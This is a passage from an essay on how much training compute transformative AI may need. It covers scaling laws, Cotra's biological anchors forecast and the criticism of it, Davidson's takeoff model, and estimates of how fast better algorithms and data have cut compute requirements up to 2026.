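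### Why companies kept increasing the compute

In March 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a short essay called *The Bitter Lesson* that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision had repeatedly built what they knew into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and simpler programs based on search or learning overtook theirs as computers improved. Sutton saw Deep Blue's victory as an example of this pattern, whereas McCarthy had seen the program's reliance on brute force as a sign that its programmers didn't understand chess well enough.

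His essay described past cases and gave no way to calculate what a larger computer would buy. The scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues published in January 2020 did, at least for predicting text. Their formula for a model that uses its compute efficiently is approximately

error ≈ (2.7 × 10^28 / training compute in FLOP)^0.05

The error measures how little probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and is zero for perfect prediction. For GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, the fraction is about 85,000, and raising it to the power of 0.05 gives an error of about 1.76. The scale is logarithmic, so the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 17%. OpenAI's results for GPT-3 show an error between 1.7 and 1.8. This match is only approximate evidence, because the two groups of models were trained on different collections of text. But Brown and colleagues found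 that the same kind of curve continued, with only small deviations, as compute increased by another factor of 100. OpenAI later reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

Such a formula makes a large investment much less risky. A company could train a series of small models, check that their errors fell along a smooth curve, and estimate the error of a run costing a thousand times more before paying for it. But it could not tell from the curve which abilities the larger model would have. GPT-3 impressed people because it could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its input, although it had been trained only to predict text.

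Branwen, the essayist who later defended Moravec against Yudkowsky, drew the most far-reaching conclusion of any writer on AI risk. He argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that researchers might reach general intelligence by training ever larger versions of fairly simple networks on varied data. A small model can lower its error by learning spelling and grammar, but after that it can improve only by learning subtler patterns, such as facts, characters' motives or the steps of an argument. GPT-3 had shown no sign that this improvement was about to stop.

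Branwen also saw a hardware overhang. GPT-3 had cost a few million dollars to train, very little by the standards of large scientific projects, so any government or big company that believed in scaling could afford a far larger model at once. Yudkowsky had used similar reasoning in 2008, but he imagined a clever program spreading over spare computers, while Branwen's overhang required only someone willing to pay for a larger model.

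Companies did become willing to scale up. Grok 3, released less than five years after GPT-3, used more than a thousand times as much compute. This supports Branwen's expectation that developers would scale up and that doing so would work, though it does not settle whether scaling is enough for general intelligence. In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez had already argued from their own, exaggerated trend that even a reasonable chance of such rapid growth made it critical to start addressing safety and malicious use immediately.

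### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), then train it to get better at the tasks people want it to do (post-training). According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most models until recently used a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. This began to change around September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely.

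Reinforcement learning can use a great deal of compute. In pretraining, the model gets a correction for every token it reads, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. Turing noted in 1950 that rewards and punishments carry little information. Epoch's estimates for two models by the Chinese company DeepSeek suggest that reinforcement learning's share of training compute grew quickly. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the company built from V3 a month later, took 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP including V3's training, so the additional training used nearly a fifth as much compute as the original model.

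Epoch estimates that, with the new methods, a developer could match an older model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, which uses round numbers, a company could cut its pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million, still spend $2 million on post-training, and get the same result. Epoch notes that the saving varies from one benchmark to another.

That saving is the main reason OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) probably took less training compute than its GPT-4.5 (February 2025). OpenAI could have applied the new post-training to a model as large as GPT-4.5, presumably with even better results. According to Epoch, this would have taken too long when Anthropic was already ahead in programming. Larger models are slower and more expensive to experiment with, and OpenAI would have needed many more suitable problems for the model to practise on. In Transformer's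 *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5's weakness at coding, compared with a smaller Anthropic model, as "a big disaster".

All of this is inferred, because OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. If the inference is right, GPT-5 departed from OpenAI's practice of using roughly a hundred times more compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT. But Epoch estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development nearly doubled in 2025, to about $9 billion, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

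Reasoning models also use more compute every time they answer. A model of GPT-3's size needs about 3.5 × 10^13 FLOP to write an answer of 100 tokens. If it first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about a hundred times as much. Earlier forecasters assumed that running a mind takes a fixed amount of compute per second. With reasoning models, the user or developer can use more compute on a hard question and often gets a better answer.

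*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes this change as one of only two breaks in trend in the history of AI, the other being the faster growth of training runs from about 2010. The best score on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with six points a year among non-reasoning models. Hardware is growing to meet the demand. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

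Epoch expected the dip in training compute to be temporary. Companies seemed able to increase post-training compute tenfold every four months while it was a small part of the total, but once post-training uses as much compute as pretraining, increasing it further requires a larger training run. Epoch therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released models under the GPT-6 name, and Anthropic has released its competing Fable models, but neither company appears to have disclosed how much compute it used to train them. In mid-2026, a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch still named it as the largest known training run.

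The compute used to train the models of 2026 can only be estimated indirectly. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest run would reach about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. Epoch estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP/s. If its owner used all of it for a single ninety-day run at 35% utilisation, the total would also be about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is an upper limit for one very large site over three months, and a company that also has to run experiments and serve customers is unlikely to devote the whole site to one model. Even full disclosure might not settle how much compute a model used, because developers can use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and there is no agreed rule for whether the large model's training counts towards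 the total.

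## Forecasts of the compute needed for training (2020 to 2023)

One way to estimate the compute needed for AI is to estimate how much computation evolution used, since evolution is the only process known to have produced human intelligence from scratch. Moravec had put a limit on the number of evolution's "survival experiments" but had not estimated the compute needed to simulate them. In a 2012 paper, *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom examined the argument that engineers should be able to produce intelligence because a blind process did, if necessary by simulating something like evolution. As Bostrom gives the calculation in *Superintelligence*, simulating the nervous systems of a billion years of evolution within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s, or between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total. Even another century of Moore's law would not supply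 that much compute, so this approach is feasible only if engineers can skip most of the search.

Shulman and Bostrom were mainly concerned with a selection effect. Intelligent beings will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, even if it fails to on nearly all others. Life on Earth may have been extremely lucky, in which case repeating as much computation as evolution did would usually produce nothing intelligent. They found some reassurance in abilities that evolved several times independently, such as problem-solving in octopuses and crows, because our own existence didn't depend on those cases.

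Cotra's 2020 forecasting model used six "biological anchors" to estimate training compute, and the evolution anchor gave the highest estimate. She first asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, if researchers had two to five years to work out the details. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that copies of this single model would have to be transformative on their own. Cotra then asked when a developer could afford that much compute. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that her numbers were "very much in flux" because she had concentrated on the structure of the forecasting model.

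### A lifetime of computation

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to work through. Cotra took the brain to perform about 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure, and supposed that a person needs about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow from a baby into an adult at the peak of their productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

This is only about three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Cotra thought it far too low for a machine, mainly because machines need much more experience than people do. AlphaStar had played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, while professional players reach their level in a few years. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language, which a machine would have to acquire some other way. She also used Christiano's brief comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts, which suggested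 that human-made products typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to manufacture than nature's versions.

She therefore multiplied the lifetime figure by 1,000, a choice she called somewhat arbitrary, and got a median of 10^27 FLOP. The median rose to 10^28 when she removed the low values that existing systems had made implausible. She gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%, partly because it implied a large chance that a transformative model could already have been trained for $1 billion or less.

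Byrnes's hope of training a mind on something like a gaming graphics card amounts to using the lifetime anchor without the factor of 1,000. He and Cotra start from similar estimates of the brain's speed and disagree mostly about whether researchers will find a learning method as efficient as the brain's.

### Three horizon lengths

Cotra gave most weight to three anchors that base the model's size on the brain and the amount of training on existing neural networks. She assumed that running the model would take 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her figure for the brain, because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. Existing networks running at human speed perform between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She divided 10^16 by about 30, a value within that range, to get 3 × 10^14 parameters, which is slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain and about 1,700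 times as many as GPT-3 has.

Cotra then estimated, from theory and earlier experiments, how many training examples such a model would need. Her estimate was about 1,700 × parameters^0.8, which grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters. How long an example lasts depends on the task. A language model gets a correction for every token, so its examples last a fraction of a second. If a model learns to run a company from whether the company prospers, each piece of feedback might take years to arrive. Cotra called this duration the effective horizon length, meaning the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It is unrelated to METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks that a finished model can complete.

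Training compute is then the model's running compute multiplied by the length of an example and the number of examples. With an example of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, the central values give

10^16 × 32,000 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^35 FLOP

Cotra used a probability distribution for each input instead of a single value, and her median for this case was somewhat lower, at 3 × 10^34. She considered horizon lengths from one second to a billion seconds, a range that alone changes the answer by nine orders of magnitude, and she called this her biggest source of uncertainty. She divided the range into three equal parts on a logarithmic scale: short (one second to 17 minutes), medium (17 minutes to about twelve days) and long (about twelve days to 32 years).

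Her case for long horizons starts from how quickly people learn. A transformative model would probably have to pick up new skills about as quickly as a person does, whether it replaced workers or did research. The standard training method adjusts every parameter slightly after each batch of examples. This is a very slow way to learn, and it had not improved much in decades. So she expected developers to use it to produce a model with a better learning process of its own, an approach called meta-learning. Evolution seems to have done this with animals. But the benefits of an animal's ability to learn appear over its lifetime, so each result took months or years. Training a model in the same way might take as long per result in simulated time.

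She also saw several ways around the wait. People can approve or correct behaviour immediately if they already know its long-term effects, as parents do when they make children brush their teeth. A model could learn short steps of reasoning and combine them into long ones. Some long-term skills may also be simple enough to need few examples. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat strong human players with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about twenty. The program was mediocre at long-term strategy but won because it was excellent at fast combat.

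Cotra thought models trained over short horizons could probably automate more than 5% of human work by value, including much customer service and some programming. Several researchers told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the compute needed to train a transformative model. She assigned a probability of 20% to short horizons, 30% to medium ones and 15% to long ones.

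### The genome and evolution

The genome anchor keeps the running compute of 10^16 FLOP/s but assumes far fewer parameters. Evolution searched only for a good genome, which in humans is about 750 million bytes and builds a much larger brain. If researchers could search a similarly small space, they would need far fewer training examples. Cotra assumed that each example would take between one and 32 years, because natural selection depends on how organisms fare over their whole lives, and got a median of 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

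She doubted that anyone could quickly design such a compact network, and she used a hypothetical case to argue against the genome anchor. Researchers want a model that learns new video games as fast as a person, and a brain somewhat smaller than a mouse's is enough, running at 10^11 FLOP/s with 3 billion parameters. With an hour of play per training example, her formula for ordinary networks gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. But a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so on the genome anchor the training would need one example for each of 750 million parameters and cost little more than $2 million. Researchers had tried to achieve this kind of learning and failed, which is easier to explain if it costs $200 million. She gave the genome anchor a weight of 10%.

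To estimate the compute used by evolution, Cotra assumed that our average ancestor's brain performed about 10,000 FLOP/s, about as much as that of a nematode, a tiny worm. She assumed a population of 10^21 at any time, giving 10^25 FLOP/s in total. Animals with neurons have existed for about 600 million years, or roughly 10^16 seconds, so the total over that time is 10^41 FLOP. This is near the lower end of Bostrom's range.

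She thought developers could use compute more efficiently than evolution did. Evolution's population sizes depended on how many animals the environment could feed, not on computational efficiency, and many animals lived or died by chance. At evolution's rate of 10^25 FLOP/s, AlphaStar's entire training run would take about a hundredth of a second, and evolution produced nothing so capable in that time. She gave the evolution-based estimate a 10% probability and kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that even 10^41 FLOP would be too little. She thought someone could defend 25% for that possibility but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%.

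| Anchor | Median with the methods of 2020 (FLOP) | Weight | Median by 2100, after better algorithms (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 10^26 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 3 × 10^29 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 × 10^30 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 3 × 10^31 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 10^34 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 10^36 |
| More than evolution | no estimate | 10% | no estimate |

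### From the requirement to the year 2050

The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10^23 FLOP, so most of these figures were at least eight orders of magnitude higher. Cotra expected cheaper computing, bigger budgets and better algorithms to close the gap. Hadshar quotes Cotra's reasons for each in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

She expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years. Prices had fallen more slowly than that over the previous decade, but faster over the longer run, and chips designed for deep learning could bring a further gain of about six times. She expected prices to level off after improving by roughly six orders of magnitude. She considered these the most likely of her estimates to be "knowably mistaken", since she had not consulted hardware experts or read the industry's own forecasts.

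She assumed that some company would spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025. By 2040 a company might spend hundreds of billions on a whole project, because the largest technology companies already had $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash and could borrow against their market value. The final training run would account for between a tenth and a half of the project's cost, so she allowed $100 billion for it. Research compute therefore enters her model only by reducing the money left for the final run. To grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in fifteen years, spending on a training run has to double about every two years. She capped this spending at 1% of the largest country's annual output, after looking at what the United States had spent on the atomic bomb and the Moon landings.

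Better algorithms would reduce the compute required. The compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard had been halving about every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress towards a transformative model, because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built. She assumed a halving time of two to three and a half years and capped the total improvement for each anchor. She said she had spent less time on these assumptions than on any other major part of her forecasting model.

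Her inputs can be combined for the year 2050. She expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025. After ten halvings of the price, it buys 4 × 10^20. One per cent of the American economy would be about $500 billion if output grew by 3% a year from 2020. A developer could then afford

4 × 10^20 FLOP per dollar × $5 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^32 FLOP

By then, better algorithms would have lowered the medium-horizon median to about 3 × 10^31 FLOP, so a developer could afford it a few years before 2050. The short-horizon, genome and lifetime medians would be affordable too, but the long-horizon one would not. The anchors with affordable medians have a combined weight of 65%. Under each of them, the requirement could still be well above the median, so the probability that enough compute is available by 2050 is lower, at about 46%. It is about 8% by 2030 and 78% by 2100.

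The exact median of the calculation was 2052. According to Epoch AI, Cotra chose 2050 as her own median because a round number suggests less precision. She thought the model probably overestimated the chance of transformative AI in the near future, when obstacles such as regulation might delay it. She thought it probably underestimated the chance in later decades, because by then researchers would have found methods that don't depend on scaling up the networks of 2020.

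### Can anyone know the requirement in advance?

Yudkowsky argued against the whole method in his 2021 essay. He repeated his old argument that we can learn little about machines that work differently from the brain by counting the brain's operations. He added that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

This objection is strongest against the lifetime and evolution anchors, whose totals come directly from biology. The horizon anchors take only the model's size from the brain and base the rest on experience with neural networks. But size strongly affects training compute, because a larger model also needs more examples. Cotra noted that making the model ten times bigger raises the training compute about a hundredfold. If 10^13 FLOP/s is enough to run a transformative model, her horizon estimates are too high by more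 than five orders of magnitude.

Yudkowsky's other objection developed his point from 2013 that there is no fixed amount of hardware at which AI becomes possible. The amount needed falls as researchers learn more, and nobody knows the shape of that curve or where on it researchers will be in 2040. Cotra started from the knowledge of 2020 and assumed steady improvement. Yudkowsky thought that if AI arrived in 2040, its builders would be using a method nobody knew in 2020, so the compute needed to train an enormous network by the old method would be irrelevant. If AI arrived in 2025 by a known method, the forecast would also be wrong. He also pointed out that 2050 was thirty years away, which is how far off people have traditionally placed AI. He thought Cotra's method revealed very little about when AI would arrive and, separately, that her dates were probably too late. He gave few numbers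 of his own, but Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* mentions that he once offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously.

Shulman replied that forecasts should put compute first because it had grown by many orders of magnitude, far more than any other input to AI research, including human labour. If progress depended mainly on labour, a fairly modest increase in the number of researchers would have to explain all of it. This is a good reason to expect AI progress to follow the growth of compute. It doesn't show that the amount needed is 10^34 FLOP or any other figure, so it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's point about the unknown curve.

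Karnofsky, who in *Forecasting Transformative AI* had called Cotra's model the most informative forecast he knew of, defended it differently. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but valued the model because it describes a crude method that would probably work if someone could pay for it. If that method becomes affordable by a certain year, transformative AI will probably exist by then, and it will come sooner if somebody finds a cheaper way. On this reading, Cotra doesn't have to predict what AI developers will know in 2040, because new knowledge can only lower the cost.

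Yudkowsky anticipated this defence in his essay. If the expensive method becomes affordable by 2050, and cheaper methods will probably be found first, then the median forecast for AI should be earlier than 2050, but Cotra's was not. And if the expensive method would fail because some essential idea is missing, 2050 isn't a bound. I think Karnofsky's reading is the best one, but accepting it means expecting most of the anchors to be overestimates of the compute that developers will need.

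### How much depends on a few inputs

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the long report's forecast depends on just one or two parameters. Horizon length is an obvious candidate, since it can change the training requirement by nine orders of magnitude. Prices and spending also greatly affect the date. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, about several of the model's inputs. They expected the price of computing to halve every 4.1 years and spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years. When Hadshar put these answers into Cotra's model and left her training requirements unchanged, the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090.

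The difference in spending had the greatest effect, and the superforecasters' forecast was too low. They expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but when Hadshar wrote in 2023, Epoch AI estimated that a company had already spent more. Their answers also don't show that they believed the model. With their inputs, it gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their own median estimate was below 4%.

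Kokotajlo later recalled changing each number in Cotra's spreadsheet to the one he thought right and getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked why he didn't admit that he had started with his intuition and then looked for inputs to match it. Kokotajlo answered that he remembered the model changing his intuitions, though it was hard to be sure, and he accepted that intuition still played a central part. Using such a model forces people to state which of their assumptions lead to 2030 or 2090, but it doesn't establish which assumptions are true.

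In a 2021 essay, *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo tried to judge the requirement without the anchors. He asked what researchers could do with the methods of 2020 if they had a trillion times more compute, or about 10^35 FLOP for a single project. They could train a very large successor to AlphaStar on a library of computer games as well as on text, simulate the evolution of intelligent creatures, or run crude models of a scanned brain. He thought at least one such project would very probably produce transformative AI, whereas Cotra's weights imply only about a 50% chance that 10^35 FLOP would be enough.

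Kokotajlo also expected less than 10^35 FLOP to suffice. Someone who is 80% confident that twelve more orders of magnitude are enough, and has no reason to think that only the last few matter, should be about 40% confident that the first six are enough. That would put a 40% chance on a requirement below 10^29 FLOP, which Cotra expected developers to be able to afford in the 2030s. The weakness of the exercise is that it relies on imagining projects that nobody can try. Moravec's faith in brute force had the same weakness in 1976, but Kokotajlo had better grounds for believing in it, because by 2021 several brute-force methods had worked at smaller scales.

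### The revisions of 2022 and 2023

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She now thought that a model might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, which made short horizons more plausible. She also thought AI could be transformative without being able to do most jobs, if it was good enough at programming and similar work to speed up AI research.

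Her estimate of prices changed as well. She had based her original figure on a chip from 2018, public rental prices and the assumption that developers used a third of a chip's peak speed. Newer chips offered two to three times the performance for the money, large companies paid a half to a third of the public price, and utilisation had risen to perhaps 50%. Together these corrections raised the amount of computation she expected a dollar to buy in 2025 about tenfold, to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP. But she became less confident that anyone would pay for a $1 billion training run by 2025, after technology companies lost much of their market value that year.

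Cotra's calculation treated AI as arriving once enough compute was available. Her colleague Tom Davidson, in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), added the effects of the less capable AI systems that would come first. His best guess was that training an AI able to do every cognitive task that people do would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 methods. He assumed that an AI able to do a fifth of those tasks, weighted by economic value, would take 10,000 times less. Such a system would already help design chips and improve algorithms, and its earnings would attract more investment. Effective compute would then grow faster, leading to more capable systems that would speed up its growth further.

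In Davidson's central case, AI goes from doing a fifth of this work to all of it in about three years, and reaches that point in the early 2040s. His compute requirement is about thirty times Cotra's median for medium horizons, but his date is earlier than her original one because he modeled AI speeding up its own development. A forecaster can therefore overestimate the compute needed and still predict AI too late or too early, depending on how fast effective compute grows. The factor of 10,000 is a guess, and the speed of the transition depends heavily on it.

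The highest prominent estimate of the brain's speed from these years was 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, who thought Cotra much too optimistic, gave it in *Transformative AGI by 2043 Is <1% Likely* (2023), an entry in Open Philanthropy's essay contest on the future of AI. At that speed, doing one person's work would take about 100,000 H100s, the best chips then available, and would cost $200,000 an hour even at $2 an hour for each chip. They required AI to do almost any job for at most $25 an hour, and gave a 16% chance that computing would become cheap enough for that by 2043.

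"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" estimates the compute needed to run AI, as the 1990s estimates did. Its estimate would matter less if AI did not have to match the brain's computation. GPT-3 needs only about 10^12 FLOP/s to work at reading speed, though it can't do most jobs. The high compute estimate was also not the main reason for the paper's conclusion. Multiplying the probabilities of ten conditions, including cheap robots, enough chips and electricity, and no major war, gave 0.4%. If cheap computing and a sufficient supply of chips and power had both been certain, the result would still have been only about 5%.

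## How fast better algorithms have cut the compute needed (2020 to 2026)

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a transformative model every two to three and a half years. Nobody has built such a model, so researchers can't check this directly. They can instead pick a level of performance that AI has already reached, such as an error rate at sorting photographs, and track how much compute each year's best method needs to reach it. A method that needs a tenth of the compute is ten times as efficient.

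Before the deep-learning boom, Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, compared the gains from better algorithms with those from better hardware in logic problems, chess and Go, physics simulations, factoring, mixed integer programming (a type of optimisation), and some forms of machine learning. According to MIRI's announcement of the report, the institute wanted the data for the questions about self-improving AI that Yudkowsky was writing about that year. Grace found that algorithms had brought 50 to 100% as much improvement as hardware, mostly in small steps. She considered these figures optimistic, partly because people notice and measure the problems on which progress is fast. Machine learning fitted the pattern badly. According to AI Impacts' summary of her findings, gains in its accuracy had been shrinking steeply for decades, although progress on some vision tasks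 had recently sped up.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracked the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. Between 2012 and 2019 it fell by a factor of 44, to about 10^16 FLOP. It halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7 times a year. Moore's law would have brought an elevenfold gain over the same seven years. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu later found faster progress in image recognition. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives their estimate as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5 times, with an 80% range of 1.8 to 6 times.

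### From predicting text to passing tests

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of English text. Two language models rarely have exactly the same error, so the researchers fitted a scaling law with an additional term for the date, in which a later model counts as if it were larger and had been trained on more text. They found that the compute needed for a given error halved about every 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain per year, which people usually round to 3. Growth in compute still contributed more to the models' improvement than better methods did.

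The study's formula assumes that everyone's methods were equally good at any given time, but some laboratories had better algorithms and data than others. If those laboratories also used more compute, the fit can count gains from better methods as gains from compute, or the reverse. Parker Whitfill, who raised this problem, argued that the true rate might be much lower. Anson Ho, the study's first author, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The same survey gives a wider 95% range for the study's estimate, a factor of 1.5 to 64 a year, based on updated data.

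Predicting text is also a narrow test. In December 2025 Ho and other colleagues used Epoch's Capabilities Index instead, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

With base-ten logarithms, k is the number of points a tenfold increase in compute adds to the index, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from twelve models in three generations of Meta's Llama, then calculated b for other models and measured how fast it rose. If b rises by r points a year, a year of progress is worth a factor of 10^(r/k) in compute. Because k is in the exponent, a small error in it has a large effect. If r is 10 points, for example, the gain is tenfold when k is 10 but about threefold when k is 20. Their main estimate was a factor of 6 a year, and the 95% ranges ran from 2 to 50 depending on which family of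 models they used to estimate k.

### Catching up with a leader

Aaron Scher of MIRI's technical governance team used a simpler method and got a much higher number in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He took scores from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For every fifth point on the index, he listed the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The slopes from 2023 to 2025 imply that the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 57 a year on a weighted average, or 16 at the median.

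The slopes ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year, because each line passes through only a few models. Ho gives an extreme example of what can go wrong, in which GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the training compute, by Epoch's estimates. As an annual rate, that is 5^12, or more than 200 million. Scher didn't take his own averages at face value, and his overall guess was 20 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

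Most of the gap between 3 and 60 comes from measuring different things. Scher measured how fast developers, using any available method, catch up with a level that somebody has already reached. Those methods include distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. Ho's example is DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher, not counting the compute spent on the teacher itself. Distillation therefore greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce a known ability but, as Ho points out, doesn't give a company whose largest run used 10^25 FLOP any abilities beyond those of its best model. We can use the catch-up rate to estimate how soon a second developer would have enough compute for transformative AI. The compute the first developer will need depends on progress at the frontier, which is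 probably slower. Frontier progress is also harder to measure, because we would have to know what an old method would have achieved with far more compute than anyone gave it.

Higher running costs can offset some of the savings in training. Scher compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was more capable and had taken about a tenth of the compute to train, equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold a year. But it reasons at length before answering, and its answers cost more than those of the older model, even though the older model has more than twice as many parameters. Scher thought running costs mattered little for catastrophic risk, since they are usually small compared with what a dangerous group could spend. Running costs have also been falling. Hans Gundlach, a researcher at MIT, and his colleagues found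 that the price of a given benchmark result had dropped 5- to 10-fold a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they attributed a drop of about 3-fold a year to more efficient algorithms.

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, suspected that Scher's result depended on Grok 3 and a very large Llama model. He thought their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both models, the average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so Shah withdrew the claim. He still thought Scher's numbers were too high, because developers increasingly tune models for the benchmarks and reasoning models move some of the compute from training to running. But he agreed that 3 times a year was too low an estimate for catching up.

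In his post, Scher also predicted that by 29 September 2026 somebody would train a model that matched DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had taken. Shah responded by predicting 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about a thirteenth. The two predictions are so close that the result could hardly favour one over the other, and Scher also expected the index itself to change in the meantime.

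### How much of the progress is better data

Ho's own best guess is that overall progress, including post-training, makes methods 10 times more efficient each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. He finds this hard to reconcile with how little has changed inside the models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have broadly similar designs, but they came out nearly six years apart, so at that rate methods would have become about a million times more efficient between them.

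One explanation is that developers improved the training data more than the algorithms. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) compared Llama 2, trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, with Alibaba's Qwen3, which was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He suspected that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, which no benchmark covers. If so, part of the measured gain comes from training on the kinds of material that benchmarks test. This may be a good way to build a useful system, but a rate measured on benchmarks will overstate progress on tasks for which nobody has produced such material.

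Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this with new training runs. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model design and a public collection of text, with the designs running from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. They trained small models on different combinations of design and text and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newer designs by a factor of 3.7. When they changed both together, Patel and Han measured a gain of about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, well below the 44-fold obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

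This is the best direct evidence that data mattered more than design in small models, but it is weaker evidence about large ones. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, because they have room for both good and mediocre text, and filtering too strictly leaves too little to train on. They also argue that newer designs mainly helped by keeping very large training runs from breaking down, which an experiment with small models can't measure. They did not test synthetic text, distillation or reinforcement learning.

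| Work | Fixed level of performance | Period | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7 | none given |
| Ho and colleagues | Error in predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 1.5–64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Epoch's Capabilities Index | to 2025 | 6 | 2–50 |
| Scher | Artificial Analysis's index, catching up | 2023–2025 | 16 or 57 | 2–200 around a guess of 20 |
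| Patel and Han | Ten easy benchmarks, small models | 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |

Differences in the yearly gain compound. Between 2020 and 2026, a gain of 1.57 times a year makes methods 15 times as efficient, 2.8 times a year makes them about 500 times as efficient, and 10 times a year makes them a million times as efficient. Estimates that convert the training compute of 2026 into "effective compute" at 2020 efficiency are therefore just as uncertain.

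### Gains that appear only at large scale

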